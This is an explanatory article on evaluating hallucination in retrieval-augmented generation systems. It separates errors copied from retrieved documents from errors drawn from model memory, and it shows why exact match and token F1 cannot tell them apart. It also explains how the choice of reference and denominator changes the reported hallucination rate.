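# Measuring hallucination in retrieval-augmented generation: telling errors taken from the documents from errors taken from the model's memory

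## How a retrieval system answers and the ways it goes wrong

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives passages from a collection of documents before it answers a question. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a text, one word or piece of a word at a time. On its own, it can answer only from what it learned in training. Retrieval gives it access to documents that are private, newer than its training, or too obscure for it to have learned much from them. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a test of legal research tools, describes this as moving from a closed-book to an open-book setting.

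The retrieved documents can be wrong, though, and a model may still answer from memory when it has them. Both failures can produce the same false sentence, but they need different fixes.

### From question to answer

The term "retrieval-augmented generation" comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) by Lewis, Perez and colleagues, and later systems still follow its outline. The documents are prepared before anyone asks a question. Lewis and colleagues split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. A neural network turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar content had vectors close together, and an index stored the vectors. The collection that a system can search is its knowledge base.

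A second network turns each question into a vector too. The system scores each passage by the inner product of its vector and the question's (the sum of their position-by-position products) and keeps the k highest-scoring passages; in training, k was 5 or 10. Simpler retrievers match keywords. In both cases, the selected passages are the retrieved context, the only part of the knowledge base the model receives for that question. If the document with the answer ranks just below the cutoff, the model can't use it.

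A document can also be similar to a question without being relevant to it. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a commercial legal tool, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real case with a plaintiff named William Luther, and attributed the opinion to Wilgarten. It probably retrieved the case because the words "judge" and "Luther" brought the case's vector close to the question's.

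In the last step the system joins the question and the passages into one input, the prompt, and the model generates an answer. The original design did this once per passage and averaged the results:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

Here x is the question, y is the answer, and the sum runs over the k retrieved passages z, each with the weight p(z | x) that the retriever gives it. Most current systems put all the passages into a single prompt and leave the model to weigh them. This is simpler, but it removes the explicit weights that would help trace an answer to a passage.

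The output also depends on the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Lewis and colleagues call these the parametric memory, in contrast to the "non-parametric memory" of the document index. In this sense, parametric memory covers whatever the model can state without any document. In one example, a version of their system that could reweigh the passages for every word was writing about Ernest Hemingway. The passage that mentions *The Sun Also Rises* had a high weight at the word "Sun", but then the passages' weights evened out, which suggested that the model could finish the title without a passage. So they gave the underlying model the words "The Sun" with no documents, and it completed the title.

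The same thing happens with whole answers. On Natural Questions, a standard question set, their system was right 11.8 percent of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer. A system that can only copy out spans of text would have scored zero. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that the leading models of 2024 did this much more often, answering 35 to 62 percent of questions correctly when the passages did not hold enough information for a definite answer. They attributed most of these correct answers to memory. Others came from guesses on yes-or-no questions, which have an even chance of being right, or from cases where a passage supplied one step of the reasoning and the model inferred the rest.

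### Support and truth

One answer can mix good and bad statements. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that correctly says a bicycle has pedals to spin the wheels and handlebars to steer, but wrongly says it burns fuel to keep up speed. The natural unit to judge is therefore the claim, a single statement that an evaluator can check by itself. Claim-level metrics score each claim separately.

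There are two things to ask about a claim. Does it follow from the retrieved context? And is it true? Fadeeva and colleagues call support "faithfulness" and truth "factuality". In practice "true" means that the claim agrees with a reference answer, the answer that the evaluator takes as correct. Neither property settles the other, so there are four possibilities:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
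| **The retrieved context supports the claim** | Correct and supported | Grounded error |
| **The retrieved context does not support the claim** | Correct but unsupported | Unsupported error |

Take the question "When did the Eiffel Tower open?" Construction began in January 1887 and the tower opened in May 1889, so the reference answer is 1889. Five answers fill the table, with two of them in the bottom right cell:

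- 1889, read from a passage. A retrieved passage gives the opening year and the model repeats it. The claim is supported and true.
- 1889, from memory. The passages describe the ironwork and the lifts but give no year, and the model supplies one from its training. The claim is true but unsupported. If the system is meant to answer only from its documents, this is parametric leakage, a term that covers right and wrong answers alike.
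- 1887, copied from a faulty passage. The passage gives 1887 as the opening year. This is a grounded error, a wrong claim that the retrieved context supports.
- 1890, from memory. Again no passage gives a year, and this time the model's memory is wrong. This is a parametric error.
- 1887, misread. The passage correctly puts the start of building in 1887 and the opening in 1889, and the model attaches the wrong year to the opening. This is a misreading, an unsupported error that garbles or wrongly combines what the passages contain.

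Grounded errors are easy to underrate because the answer looks well sourced and the document may once have been right. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where the correct answer had changed. In a stress test of GPT-5.5, a single outdated document overturned 74 of the 83 medical answers that the model had right without retrieval. Other models in the study followed up-to-date documents in 97 to 100 percent of trials. So the models readily use documents but are bad at noticing when one no longer applies.

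### What a comparison of texts can show

An evaluator can observe whether a claim has support by comparing the answer with the retrieved passages and checking whether the claim follows from them. Some cases will be hard, but the evaluator needs no other information to decide them.

A model's final answer may not show whether a claim came from the retrieved passage or the model's memory. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses the question of whether cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, with a retrieved passage that repeats the popular belief that it does. A model that answers "yes" may be following the false passage. The same "no" could come from a model that noticed the conflict, ignored the passage, or repeated what it had memorized.

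This applies to correct answers too. When a passage gives the year 1889 and the model answers 1889, the passage supports the answer, but that doesn't prove the model used the passage, because it might have given the same year without it.

An unsupported claim can come from the model's memory, from a misreading of the documents, or from an error in the question, as with the name Wilgarten, which came from the user. Fadeeva and colleagues treat every unsupported claim as a product of memory when they choose how to estimate whether it is true. This may be adequate as a working assumption, but it doesn't reliably identify where an error came from.

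An example in *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard it can be to tell whether an error came from the document or from the model's memory. A retrieved document recommends 3D ultrasounds between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy and adds that the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. The model's answer recommended weeks 20 to 32 "for the best pictures". Sun and colleagues present this as a conflict between the document and the model's memory, which they give as 24 to 32 weeks. But the range in the answer appears in the document, attached to a different statement, just as 1887 appears in the Eiffel Tower passage. Judging from the texts alone, misreading is the more likely explanation. An evaluator would need a further test to be more certain, such as asking the model the same question without the passages.

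*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on difficult questions that required citations, checking whether each cited source was real and correctly described and whether it contained the claimed content. On research questions, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate of bad references from 38.6 to 7.0 percent and its rate of content failures from 83.9 to 29.5 percent. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on, the content failure rate with web search was still 51.6 percent. The models mostly found real sources but credited some of them with things they did not contain. Some of these errors are probably misreadings. Others may come from the models' memory, because many of the papers were PDF files that the models could not open from the links.

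### What people mean by "hallucination"

The usual term for these errors is hallucination, but its meaning has changed over time. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the change. In machine translation, the word meant output unrelated to the source text. In summarization, it meant anything the source did not support, even if true. It now commonly means fluent falsehood. Suppose a prompt includes the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street", and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call that reply a hallucination because the prompt does not support it, while a researcher who works on general question answering might not, because the reply is true.

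Work on RAG inherited both senses. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, a collection of labelled RAG outputs, judge an answer against the provided text. Their categories include "evident conflict", such as a wrong number or a misspelled name, and "subtle conflict", where a changed term shifts the meaning. Fadeeva and colleagues object that this brands true statements as hallucinations, and they reserve the word for falsehoods. Magesh and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated if it is false or if it cites a source that does not back it up. The definitions sort the five Eiffel Tower answers differently:

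| Answer | Not supported by the context (Niu and colleagues) | False (Fadeeva and colleagues) | False or wrongly cited (Magesh and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889, read from a passage | no | no | no |
| 1889, from memory | yes | no | only if it cites a passage |
| 1887, copied from a faulty passage | no | yes | yes |
| 1890, from memory | yes | yes | yes |
| 1887, misread | yes | yes | yes |

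Under each of the two simpler definitions, three of the five answers are hallucinations, but not the same three. Two evaluators using different definitions could therefore report the same rate and disagree about which answers to fix.

Even "grounded" has more than one meaning. Magesh and colleagues use it in a lawyer's sense, so they call an answer "misgrounded" if it faithfully follows a case from the wrong jurisdiction, although a computer scientist would call that answer grounded. Vendors use terms even more loosely. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", which Magesh and colleagues find true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents.

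Researchers also disagree about whether an error must be stated confidently to count as a hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue that the word should apply only to errors the model states without any sign of doubt, which would exclude a wrong answer such as "I'm not sure, perhaps 1890". In their audit of 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, only 35 percent defined it as a confident or plausible error.

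Fan and colleagues divide hallucination into two kinds. In-context hallucination is output that the documents in the prompt do not support. In-parameter hallucination is output that disagrees with what the model's weights encode. Evaluators can't look that up directly, so they usually check the output against general world knowledge instead. Fan and colleagues' own definition counts output as hallucination only if neither the documents nor the weights support it, and it treats retrieval errors and outdated training data as separate problems. Under that definition, the copied 1887 would be a retrieval error, not a hallucination.

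Read strictly, an "in-parameter hallucination" is an answthat conflicts with what the model's weights encode. Despite the similar name, this is nearly the opposite of a parametric error, which comes from the model's memory. Suppose training has left a model with a firm link between the Eiffel Tower and 1890. If the model answers 1890 from memory, that is a parametric error but not an in-parameter hallucination, because the answer agrees with the weights.

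Liu and colleagues suggest that every evaluation state what it treats as true, what information the model had access to, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. For RAG, they give the documents precedence over the model's memory. That is reasonable for a system that is supposed to stick to its documents, but it can count a true answer as a hallucination, for example when a faulty passage gives 1887 and the model correctly answers 1889 from memory.

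### Why the source of an error matters

Fixing a grounded error means correcting the passage, withdrawing it, or getting the retriever to rank a better one above it. When Ahmed and colleagues used a ranking that favours recent documents, the share of correct answers that outdated passages overturned fell by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. The ranking helped little when the documents had no dates.

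The remedy for a parametric error depends on what the knowledge base holds. If it contains the opening year, better retrieval may still find it. If it does not, no ranking will help, and the remedy is a model that declines to answer. Retrieval can make models decline less often. In tests by Joren and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1 percent of questions without passages and 52 percent with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100 percent to 18.6 percent. They then built a filter that combines the model's stated confidence with a check on whether the passages suffice, and withholds doubtful answers. Among the questions the models answered, the filter raised the share of correct answers by 2 to 10 percent. They did not make it decline whenever the passages were insufficient, because that would have discarded all the correct answers models give in those cases.

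Neither remedy does much to reduce misreadings, because the right passage is already in the prompt. Reducing them requires a model that uses the passages more accurately.

Instructing a model to follow the documents, which is meant to reduce errors from memory, can also increase errors from the documents. When Ahmed and colleagues added this instruction, the share of correct answers that an outdated document overturned rose from 30 to 66 percent for a Llama model and from 37 to 75 percent for a Qwen model.

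## Why exact match and token F1 cannot separate the errors

To choose between these remedies, an evaluator has to know which kind of error a system makes. Exact match and token F1, the most familiar scores for question answering, do not help with this. They compare the words of an answer with those of a reference answer and ignore the retrieved context, so they cannot distinguish an error copied from a document from an error from the model's memory. They often misjudge even whether an answer is correct. New papers on RAG still report them, and they are easy to compute and repeatable.

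### How the two scores work

*SQuAD* (2016), by Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, gave exact match and token F1 their standard form. The dataset has 107,785 questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia articles. A system had to answer each question by selecting a span of text from a given passage. Every answer therefore came from the passage, so the scores did not need to check its source.

The scoring code first normalises both texts. It converts them to lower case and deletes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match (EM) then gives an answer one point if it is identical to a reference answer:

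EM = 1 if the answer equals at least one reference answer, otherwise 0

Token F1 gives partial credit. It treats each text as a bag of tokens (here, words), ignoring their order, and counts the tokens that the two texts share:

precision = shared tokens / tokens in the answer

recall = shared tokens / tokens in the reference answer

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Token F1 equals twice the number of shared tokens divided by the total number of tokens in both texts. If a question has several reference answers, the highest F1 counts. The score for a test set is the average over its questions.

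Suppose the reference answer is "8 September 2010" and a system answers "September 8, 2010", a mismatch much like one in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023). EM is 0 because the order differs, while F1 is 1. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one crowdworker's answers against those of others, EM was 77.0 percent and F1 was 86.8 percent. The scores fell short of 100 percent mostly because of optional words. For example, one person might select "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough", which gives an F1 of 0.67.

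### The documents make no difference to the score

In the Eiffel Tower example, the reference answer is 1889. A correct answer gets 1 on EM and F1 whether the model read the year in a passage or remembered it. The copied 1887, the remembered 1890 and the misread 1887 all get 0.

Exact match and token F1 are both functions s(a, r) of the answer a and the reference answer r, so changing the retrieved context c does not affect the score if a and r stay the same. For example, the answer "1887" is a grounded error if the model was given the faulty passage and a misreading if it was given the correct one, but it scores 0 in both cases.

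No threshold can separate document errors from memory errors when their scores are equal, because equal scores always fall on the same side of it. Combining EM with F1 or averaging the scores doesn't help either. If two systems each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, they have the same EM, even if one copied all its errors from outdated documents and the other made all of its errors from memory.

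Published comparisons show that exact match (EM) and F1 can be a poor guide to whether the documents support an answer. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (Jia, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model correctly dates the Eiffel Tower to 1889, then adds counts of iron parts and rivets that the passage does not mention. The extra words lower F1, but supported extra words would lower it just as much. In tests with the model Qwen3-8B on RAGTruth, the system MAIN-RAG had a higher F1 than MA-RAG, 45.5 against 43.3 percent, but 40.3 percent of its answers contained unsupported claims, against 33.0 percent of MA-RAG's. The paper's own system had a slightly lower EM than its strongest rival, 38.2 against 39.6 percent, but it cut the share of answers with unsupported claims from 32.0 to 21.2 percent.

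The same limitation applies to language models that grade answers from the same inputs. The judge in *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a test of search agents, receives the question, the response and the reference answer, and is told to consider only whether the answers match. Such a judge can handle differences in wording, but it has no basis for labelling the two 1887 answers differently. A longer response might contain a hint about its source, such as a citation, but the judge has no passages to check it against.

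Evaluators can learn something about memory by comparing a system's EM scores with and without retrieval, but the information comes from the experiment rather than from EM. The comparison still works if a person grades the answers, whereas EM no longer helps if one of the runs is dropped. Similarly, *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge* (2024) compares a model's answers with those it gave from memory and with the conflicting answers in documents it then received. On Natural Questions, where FLAN-T5-XL had the right answer in memory, its new answers contained 83 percent of the tokens in the documents' answers and 14 percent of those in its own earlier answers. Token overlap could show which source the new answers matched only because the experimenters had arranged for the two sources to disagree.

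### Correct answers with low scores

Even as a measure of correctness, F1 can rank a wrong answer above a correct one. If the reference answer is "opened in 1889", the wrong answer "opened in 1887" shares two of its three tokens with the reference, so its F1 is 2 × 2 / (3 + 3) = 0.67. Scoring drops the article from the correct answer "the year was 1889", which then shares one of its three remaining tokens, so its F1 is 2 × 1 / (3 + 3) = 0.33. Any threshold low enough to accept the correct answer also accepts the wrong one. EM gives both answers 0.

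This became a serious problem once models wrote full sentences instead of copying short spans from passages. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, manually checked 12 systems' answers to 301 questions from Natural Questions. InstructGPT, a language model from OpenAI, had an EM of 12.6 percent, but the human judges accepted 71.4 percent of its answers. When its prompt included 64 sample questions with answers, EM rose by 21 points, but the share of answers the judges accepted rose by only 4. Most of the gain in EM probably came from the model imitating the short form of the reference answers.

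The ranking of systems also changed when people judged the answers. The system with the highest EM, 53.2 percent, fell behind the prompted InstructGPT, which had an EM of 33.9 percent. Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Measured against the human ranking, it was 0.23 for EM and 0.37 for F1. About half of the correct answers that EM rejected meant the same as a reference answer. Another 14 percent came from ambiguous questions or mistakes in the reference answers, such as naming the K'iche' as Mexico's largest ethnic group.

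Adlakha and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, found that when exact match (EM) is wrong, it is almost always because it rejects a correct answer. EM accepted only 22 percent of the 961 answers that people judged correct, and one of the 239 that they judged incorrect. On Natural Questions, Llama-2 had an EM of 0.64 percent, against 46.57 percent for an older system trained on that dataset. Yet Llama-2's answers contained an average of 59 percent of the reference tokens, against 54 percent for the older system.

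These models are now old, but later studies found the same weakness. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared scores with human labels on 1,288 answers. The correlation was 0.22 for EM, 0.40 for F1 and 0.85 for the best model judge. None of the six F1 thresholds tested raised the F1 correlation above 0.451. In *ListQA* (2026), which includes answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, a model judge also agreed with people more often than a threshold on ROUGE, another word-overlap score.

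### A hallucination rate built from mismatched words

A reported "hallucination" rate can also be based on token comparisons. In *KG-RAG*, Sanmartín (2024) converted web text into a knowledge graph, a network of facts that each link two entities, and had a language model search it step by step. On about 100 questions, the reported hallucination rate was 15 percent, compared with 30 percent for a system that retrieved text by vector similarity. Sanmartín takes the lower rate as a sign that the graph system keeps to factual content better and generates less unsupported content.

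However, the figure counts an answer as hallucinated if it contains information missing from the reference answer, even if the retrieved facts support that information. The test looks for tokens that do not match the reference, together with phrases such as "I don't know". Read literally, the definition includes such phrases among the signs of hallucination, though Sanmartín may have meant to exempt refusals. A manual review of the flagged answers could remove false alarms, but it could not find hallucinations that the test had missed. Because the definition doesn't use the retrieved facts, it treats the copied 1887 and the remembered 1890 alike.

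The other results suggest that the graph system may have answered less often than the vector system. Its EM was 19 percent against 28, and its F1 was 25 percent against 37. On a lenient accuracy measure, which requires only one word in common with the reference answer, it scored 32 percent against 46. So at least 53 percent of its responses were neither accurate by this measure nor hallucinated, compared with at least 24 percent for the vector system. Many of the graph system's responses in this group were probably refusals, because its search returns an apology after three failed attempts.

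If all of them were refusals and no answer counted as both accurate and hallucinated, the graph system hallucinated in 15 of every 47 answers it gave, or 32 percent, and the vector system in 30 of every 76, or 39 percent. This gap is much smaller than 15 against 30, and with so few questions it could easily be due to chance.

### Requiring the right source page

One way to repair EM is to give credit only when the system also retrieves the right source. Petroni, Piktus and colleagues (2020), in *KILT*, brought together eleven datasets that use the same copy of Wikipedia. For each answer, they listed one or more sets of pages that contain the evidence. If a set has R pages and r of them are among the top R pages that the system retrieves, then

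R-precision = r / R

KILT-EM = EM if R-precision is 1 for at least one set, otherwise 0

For Lewis and colleagues' RAG system, this lowered the score from 44.39 to 32.69 percent on Natural Questions and from 71.27 to 38.13 percent on TriviaQA. Many correct answers therefore came without the listed page in first place. Some may have come from the model's memory, but the model could also have read them on a lower-ranked page or one missing from the list. Petroni and colleagues acknowledge that Wikipedia repeats information and that their lists may be incomplete. For Natural Questions, they had crowdworkers look for more evidence, which raised the average from 1 page per question to 1.57.

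Unlike plain EM, KILT-EM depends on which pages the system retrieved. But it gives every wrong answer 0 regardless of retrieval, so it cannot distinguish the three Eiffel Tower errors. It separates only the correct answers, and not very reliably. Its standard version checks pages, not passages, so an answer still scores 1 if the system retrieves a paragraph about ironwork from the right Wikipedia page and the model supplies 1889 from memory. Even when the paragraph does contain the year, the model may not have used it. KILT-EM is also as strict about wording as EM, so "the year was 1889" scores 0 against the reference answer "1889".

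### Comparing the answer with the passages

K-Precision, which Adlakha and colleagues proposed, brings in the text of the passages:

K-Precision = answer tokens that occur in the passages / tokens in the answer

A good answer uses only a small part of a passage, so the score doesn't penalise an answer for what it leaves out. Adlakha and colleagues compared the score with human judgements of support on 544 answers. Its rank correlation with those judgements was 0.50, close to the 0.55 for GPT-4 as a judge. The correlation for an F1 score between answer and passage was −0.10.

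The table gives all four scores for the Eiffel Tower answers, assuming that the top passage always comes from the listed Wikipedia page:

| Answer | EM | F1 | KILT-EM | K-Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889, read from a passage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1889, from memory | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1887, copied from a faulty passage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1890, from memory | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1887, misread | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

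For one-word answers like these, K-Precision and EM together separate the copied 1887 from the remembered 1890. They do not separate the copied 1887 from the misread one, because the year occurs in the passage in both cases.

Full sentences cause more trouble. Suppose the retrieved passage is "The Eiffel Tower opened in May 1889", and the evaluator normalises the texts as for EM:

| Answer | Supported? | K-Precision |
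|---|---|---|
| It welcomed its first visitors in 1889 | yes | 2/7 = 0.29 |
| The Eiffel Tower opened in 1890 | no | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| The Eiffel Tower never opened in 1889 | no | 5/6 = 0.83 |

The supported paraphrase has by far the lowest score. A longer context can make this worse, because the false sentences would get a perfect score if "never" and "1890" occurred somewhere in it for unrelated reasons. A misreading can get a perfect score too. For example, if a passage contains "building began in 1887 and the tower opened in 1889", an answer that swaps the years has exactly the same tokens.

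Adlakha and colleagues point out that a system could also get a high K-Precision by copying all its passages. In one test, they treated "I don't know" as an extra passage to make refusals count as supported. This meant a model could get a perfect score by always refusing. They therefore recommend reporting correctness and refusals alongside K-Precision.

*How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation* (2025) adapts K-Precision to check whether the documents discuss every point in an answer, instead of counting tokens. If the check is accurate, it handles paraphrase and negation. But an answer from memory still passes if a passage happens to support it.

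### Where exact match remains useful

EM is still a good first filter for correctness. It rarely accepts a wrong answer if the reference answer is right, so an evaluator can accept exact matches and send only the remaining answers to a judge. Ho and colleagues recommend this, and *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* (2026) does the same. Its judge may accept a correct answer that includes other information, as long as nothing conflicts, so unsupported additions can still pass.

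It works best when an answer has few possible wordings, such as a year, a product code or a name with a list of its variants. In *CUS-QA* (2025), where many answers are names, most automatic scores ranked whole systems on text questions much as people did. Model judges were more reliable on individual answers.

Writing the reference answers as patterns that allow several wordings also helps. Kamalloo and colleagues tried this with seven systems on an older question set. Their ranking of the systems matched the human ranking except for the two versions of InstructGPT, but the scores were still 9.9 points too low on average.

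String matching can also serve as a check on a model judge. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) uses a judge as its main scorer and repeats the analysis with string matching to see whether the results depend on the choice of scorer. Evaluators who use EM should also save the full answers and the retrieved passages, since they will need both to label whether the passages support the answers.

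## Fixing a reference knowledge base and defining the rate

A hallucination rate is the share of answers, or of claims, that fail a check against a reference. It can be interpreted only if the evaluator names that reference and says which answers the rate covers. The same run of 100 questions can give a rate of 7.8 percent or 60 percent, depending on those two choices.

### Three references

The narrowest reference is the retrieved context. If an answer adds to the passages or distorts them, the failure is in generation, because the model had the text and did not keep to it.

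The whole knowledge base is a wider reference than the retrieved context. Suppose the retriever returns passages about the Eiffel Tower's ironwork, the model answers 1889 from memory, and a document that the retriever missed also gives 1889. The knowledge base supports the answer but the retrieved context does not, which points to a retrieval failure.

The last comparison is with the truth, which in practice means the reference answer. Both the context and the knowledge base support the copied 1887, so only this comparison shows that it is wrong. A wrong answer that the documents support points to a fault in the documents.

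| Reference | Question for the evaluator | Failure it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved context | Do the passages support the answer? | Generation, if they do not |
| Whole knowledge base | Does any document support it? | Retrieval, if one does and the system missed it |
| Truth | Does it agree with the reference answer? | Document quality, if a document supports a wrong answer |

The retrieved context is part of the knowledge base, so any claim with support in the context also has support in the knowledge base. If one supporting document is enough to count a claim as supported, checking answers against the whole knowledge base instead of the context can only lower the unsupported rate or leave it unchanged. A vendor who reports "unsupported" answers without saying which reference was used may have picked the lower figure.

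### One run, several rates

Suppose a system receives 100 questions, declines 10 and answers 90, and each answer makes a single claim. The evaluator compares every answer with the retrieved context and with the reference answer:

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by the retrieved context | 66 | 8 | 74 |
| Not supported by it | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| Total | 75 | 15 | 90 |

Measured against the context, the hallucination rate is 16 out of 90, or 17.8 percent. Measured against the truth, it is 15 out of 90, or 16.7 percent. Although these rates are close, only seven answers count toward both, so an evaluator who counts only answers with both faults gets 7 out of 90, or 7.8 percent. A team that wants to lower the rate measured against the truth should start with the documents behind the eight supported errors, but correcting those documents would not change the rate measured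 against the context.

The evaluator then searches the rest of the knowledge base and finds support for 5 of the 16 answers that the retrieved passages did not support. The model never received the passages that support these 5 answers, so it must have produced them some other way, perhaps from memory. Better retrieval would have given it those passages to cite. The other 11 answers, or 12.2 percent of the 90, have no support anywhere in the knowledge base.

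Real answers usually make several claims, so the rate also depends on whether claims or answers are counted. If each of the 90 answers made four claims, and each of the 16 unsupported answers contained exactly one unsupported claim, the rate would be 4.4 percent per claim (16 out of 360) but still 17.8 percent per answer (16 out of 90).

### What to divide by

All of these rates leave out the ten declined questions. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of what models know about entities such as people and places, also excludes abstentions from the denominator of one of its two rates. Dividing by all 100 questions instead would lower the share of wrong answers from 16.7 to 15 percent.

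A very different denominator appears in the work of Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MedMemoryBench*, which tests how well medical assistants answer from stored records of earlier consultations. ("Memory" there means those records, not what a model learned in training.) They divide the wrong answers that the system gave without declining by all incorrect responses:

hallucination rate = non-refused incorrect responses / all incorrect responses

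If refusals count as incorrect, the example run has 15 wrong answers among 25 incorrect responses, a rate of 60 percent. The denominator has to include refusals, because otherwise it would equal the numerator and every system that made an error would score 100 percent.

This rate describes what a system does when it fails to give the right answer. This is useful to know in medicine, where a confident error can do more harm than "I can't tell". In the main tests, ReMem and HippoRAG-v2 each had an average accuracy of about 34 percent, but ReMem's hallucination rate was 60 percent and HippoRAG-v2's was 92 percent, because ReMem declined to answer much more often. Wang and colleagues detected refusals by matching key phrases, so a refusal in unusual words would count as a hallucination.

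However, the rate can rise when a system improves. Suppose better retrieval turns five of the ten refusals into correct answers. The system makes no new errors, but its rate rises from 60 percent (15 of 25) to 75 percent (15 of 20). The share of its answers that are wrong falls from 16.7 to 15.8 percent.

The choice of denominator can also reverse a ranking. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) asked models 6,000 questions without documents and divided the incorrect answers by all responses that were not fully correct. Grok 4 had an accuracy of 39 percent and a hallucination rate of 64 percent, while Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of only 16 percent but a hallucination rate of 26 percent. Those figures imply that Haiku was wrong on about 22 percent of all questions and Grok 4 on about 39 percent. Haiku made fewer errors because it declined more often. But the answers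 it gave were less reliable, since about 58 percent of those graded either correct or incorrect were incorrect, compared with 50 percent for Grok 4.

The number of declined questions can even be the main difference between systems. The three RAG products in *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) were right in 97.0 to 98.0 percent of the answers they attempted, but declined between 0.2 and 11.1 percent of the questions. An evaluator who publishes the raw counts, here 66, 8, 9, 7 and 10, lets readers work out most of these rates for themselves:

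| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not supported by the retrieved context | 16 / 90 | 17.8% |
| Wrong | 15 / 90 | 16.7% |
| Not supported by the context, and wrong | 7 / 90 | 7.8% |
| Not supported anywhere in the knowledge base | 11 / 90 | 12.2% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 15 / 100 | 15.0% |
| Wrong, out of all responses that were not correct | 15 / 25 | 60.0% |

The 12.2 percent also needs the number 5, which only a search of the knowledge base can supply.

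### Freezing the documents and recording coverage

That search can be repeated only if the documents stay the same. The evaluator should save a copy of the whole collection, give it a version number, and keep the settings used to split it into passages and index it, since a different split can change what the system finds. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) used a wiki about the video game Minecraft as its knowledge base. It took each page's latest revision as of 31 March 2025, so later edits to the wiki could not affect the results. The collection had 2,642 pages, split into 11,612 passages.

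The next step is to record, for every question, whether the frozen documents state the answer and where. This coverage record should hold two answers: the one in the documents and the true one. Here is what it might look like for a small collection about the Eiffel Tower:

| Question | Answer in the documents | Where | Reference answer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When did building begin? | January 1887 | History page, passage 4 | January 1887 | Covered |
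| When did it open? | 1887 | Leaflet, passage 2 | 1889 | Covered, but wrong |
| How tall is it? | 324 m and 330 m | 2019 guide, 2023 web page | 330 m | Contradictory, one source out of date |
| How many people visited in 1905? | None found | – | Not needed | Absent |

Wang and colleagues kept a similar record. They linked each of their 1,939 questions to the stored notes needed to answer it, an average of 2.62 per question. They could then measure the share of needed notes that a system retrieved and, separately, whether it answered correctly. Each question could depend only on consultations the system had already received. Licensed physicians checked the reference answers against the dialogues.

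A single yes-or-no entry in the record is too coarse for some questions. A user might ask when the tower opened and what it cost, but the documents give only the date. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) studies such questions, where a system should answer one part and decline another. The record needs a separate entry for each part of these questions.

After the run, the evaluator also records whether the retrieved context contained the answer, because a document in the knowledge base may never reach the model. In Thakur and colleagues' test, the standard retriever returned the intended passage for 91.0 percent of the 700 answerable questions and missed it for about 63. Another retrieved passage may sometimes have contained the answer. If none did and the model declined to answer, its response was sensible given the context it received, even though the knowledge base covered the question.

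Once the record is complete, the evaluator can locate most failures. If the knowledge base lacks the answer, the collection has a gap. If the knowledge base has the answer but the retrieved context doesn't, retrieval failed. If the context has the answer but the model gives an unsupported one or declines to answer, generation failed.

It is harder to show that a knowledge base lacks an answer than to show that it contains one, because a single overlooked sentence may supply the answer. The evaluator should search for the expected answer as well as for the question, since a document may state the fact in different words. Thakur and colleagues had a language model read ten passages retrieved for the question and ten retrieved for the missing fact, and they kept the question only if neither set gave the answer. They then reviewed all the unanswerable questions by hand and found none that the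 frozen wiki answered. If the evaluator uses the same retriever for this check as for the system under test, both searches may miss the same passage, so it is worth adding a second method, such as keyword search. The check applies equally to questions from real users and to questions written to be unanswerable.

### Stale, contradictory and wrong documents

Evaluators who find a faulty document should leave it unchanged in the frozen copy and flag it in the record. The deployed system would have used that document, so correcting or removing it would hide grounded errors that the evaluation is supposed to find. They can correct it in the next version of the knowledge base and rerun the evaluation to measure how much the correction helped.

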